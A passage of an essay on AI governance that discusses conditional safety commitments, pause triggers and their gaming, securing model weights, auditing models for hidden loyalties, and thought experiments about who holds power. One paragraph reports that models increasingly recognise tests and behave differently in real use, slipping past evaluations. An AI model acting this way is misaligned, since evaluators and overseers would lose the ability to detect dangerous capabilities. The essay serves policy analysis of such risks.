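
Everyone in the table shifts their view in the same direction. They still disagree at the end, but all three could vote for a law on accident reports.

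The method fails for public ownership because the same fact gives people reasons for opposite views. If AI will give enormous power to whoever controls it, someone who fears companies has more reason to want the state to own them, and someone who fears the state has more reason to oppose state ownership. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that without patterns shared across ideologies, *f* would be just a "lookup table", with a separate entry for each one.

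A reader commenting on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* doubts that facts matter to everyone in similar ways. Someone who thinks mainly about what individuals can consume and someone who thinks mainly about dignity and relationships may draw barely related conclusions from the same event.

The recommended policy directions can also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues want both rapid progress and great caution, but don't say how far to go towards either. They don't claim their list is complete, and they leave concrete proposals to later work, which would have to fit each government's or company's abilities and limits.

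One of their restrictions bears directly on favouring a developer. They leave out advice that would harm everybody if everybody followed it. If AI gave two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, "attack each other more" would be a shared pattern but a useless recommendation. Advising every government to give its national champion more support has a similar fault. If they all did so, perhaps none would gain much of a lead, and the race would be closer and more dangerous.

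### Promises with triggers and end dates

People who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. A developer or government can make a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a particular action if a particular event occurs. For example, a developer could promise to stop training within a day if outside testers found that its model could copy itself to other computers without help. The pause would end once the testers confirmed a repair, or after 90 days unless an independent board renewed it. A manager who thinks such a model is impossible can sign because she expects never to have to stop training, and one who thinks it is likely has strong reason to sign.

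Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks, a kind of "if-then" promise, in 2025. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that such frameworks control one company's decisions fairly well but are weak when a crisis involves several companies. Unless everyone agrees on triggers and responses in advance, people may do nothing or have to improvise. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, there was no shared rule for whether Anthropic should do the same.

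A useful trigger is an event that outsiders can observe, and someone who doesn't work for the developer should judge whether it has happened. The promised action should then follow without a fresh debate, and everyone should know in advance what would end it. The developers' calls for a joint pause in 2026 lacked most of these features.

Even a well-designed trigger can miss dangerous models. Suppose ten of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches eight of them but also raises a false alarm for nine of the 90 safe ones. Only eight of the 17 alarms are real, so developers will be tempted to ignore them. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly recognise when they are in a test and behave differently in real use. If this halved the number of dangerous models the test caught, six of the ten would get through.

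A second, independent signal, such as reports of accidents in real use, would help. If it caught half of the dangerous models that the test had missed, only three of the ten would go undetected. It would also add false alarms, but an expiry date on each pause would limit the harm they caused.

People can also game triggers. A developer can stop training just short of a computing threshold or choose a lenient tester, and officials can pressure a tester to find a danger in the model of a company they dislike. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures to detect a danger from failures to act on it. Committing to a trigger in advance makes it harder for people to see a danger and do nothing, but it doesn't help if nobody sees the danger.

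### Measures that help whoever is in charge

Some measures, such as protecting model weights from theft, are worth having under almost any answer to the two political choices. This protection preserves a careful company's lead if developers stay private, and the public's investment if the state owns them. A single merged project would need it at least as much.

Developers can check for hidden loyalties in a model by recording every change to its training and who made it, and by requiring people from separate teams to approve important changes. Outside testers can then look for any loyalties these steps missed. These checks protect customers from a disloyal chief executive under private ownership and citizens from a disloyal minister under public ownership, so legislators can fund them without first deciding who ought to own AI companies.

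Neither securing model weights nor vetting staff is perfectly neutral. Guards and secure buildings take up a larger share of a small developer's budget, and a rule that every developer must keep its weights secret would put open-weight developers out of business. Officials who vet staff for security can also keep out people whose politics they dislike, and restrictions meant to keep out spies can also keep out inspectors. A security law should therefore guarantee access for outside inspectors and let rejected staff appeal.

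### Imagining the power in an opponent's hands

Before supporting a new government power, people can imagine the politician they trust least using it. This helps them estimate the loss in the break-even formula. Supporters tend to underestimate that loss because they picture officials who think as they do.

The exercise resembles philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people are already partly behind such a veil, because nobody knows who will build the most advanced AI. They think most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. If the value of power equals the square root of the number of lives controlled, the certain option is worth 1 and the gamble about 0.32. On this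 view, a supporter of either party should prefer a guaranteed share of influence over AI to an even chance of having all of it.

The exercise is most useful when it leads to a change in the power's design:

| Power | What a supporter has in mind | What an opponent might do | A change that limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Prevent a disaster | Halt a model made by a critic's company | Written reasons, a quick hearing and an expiry date |
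| Choose who gets early access | Let hospitals and banks repair their systems | Reward political allies | Published criteria and an outside inspector |
| Vote the state's shares in a developer | Block a reckless release | Change what a chatbot tells voters | Votes only on a fixed list of safety decisions |

Imagining a government power in an opponent's hands can also count against powers that most people accept. A police force or a tax office is terrifying under a tyrant, but few people conclude that a country should have neither. The exercise shows how bad the outcome could be, but not how likely it is. People should therefore also imagine that the developer they trust least has a dangerous model and that no official can intervene. Someone who finds this second picture worse may accept a power that the first made them want to reject.

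The same exercise works for choosing which developer to favour. An investor can imagine their preferred company after a takeover by the owner they like least, or after its safety team has resigned. If they would then fear the company's lead, they can ask for protections that would survive the change, such as outside evaluators whose access the new owner could not cancel.

Critics object that rules which look neutral still favour somebody. A sunset clause favours whoever would gain when the law lapses, since they only have to block its renewal. If renewal needed 60 votes, the 44 Republicans in the new Senate could block it by refusing to end debate. A permanent law favours its supporters, because its opponents would need 60 votes to repeal it. No default treats the two sides equally, but legislators can choose one by asking which mistake would be harder to reverse. A reporting duty could be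 permanent, since the harder mistake to reverse may be a lapse that lets developers hide accidents. A power to shut down a company's models could expire unless Congress votes to keep it, since misuse that destroys the company may be harder to reverse than a lapse.
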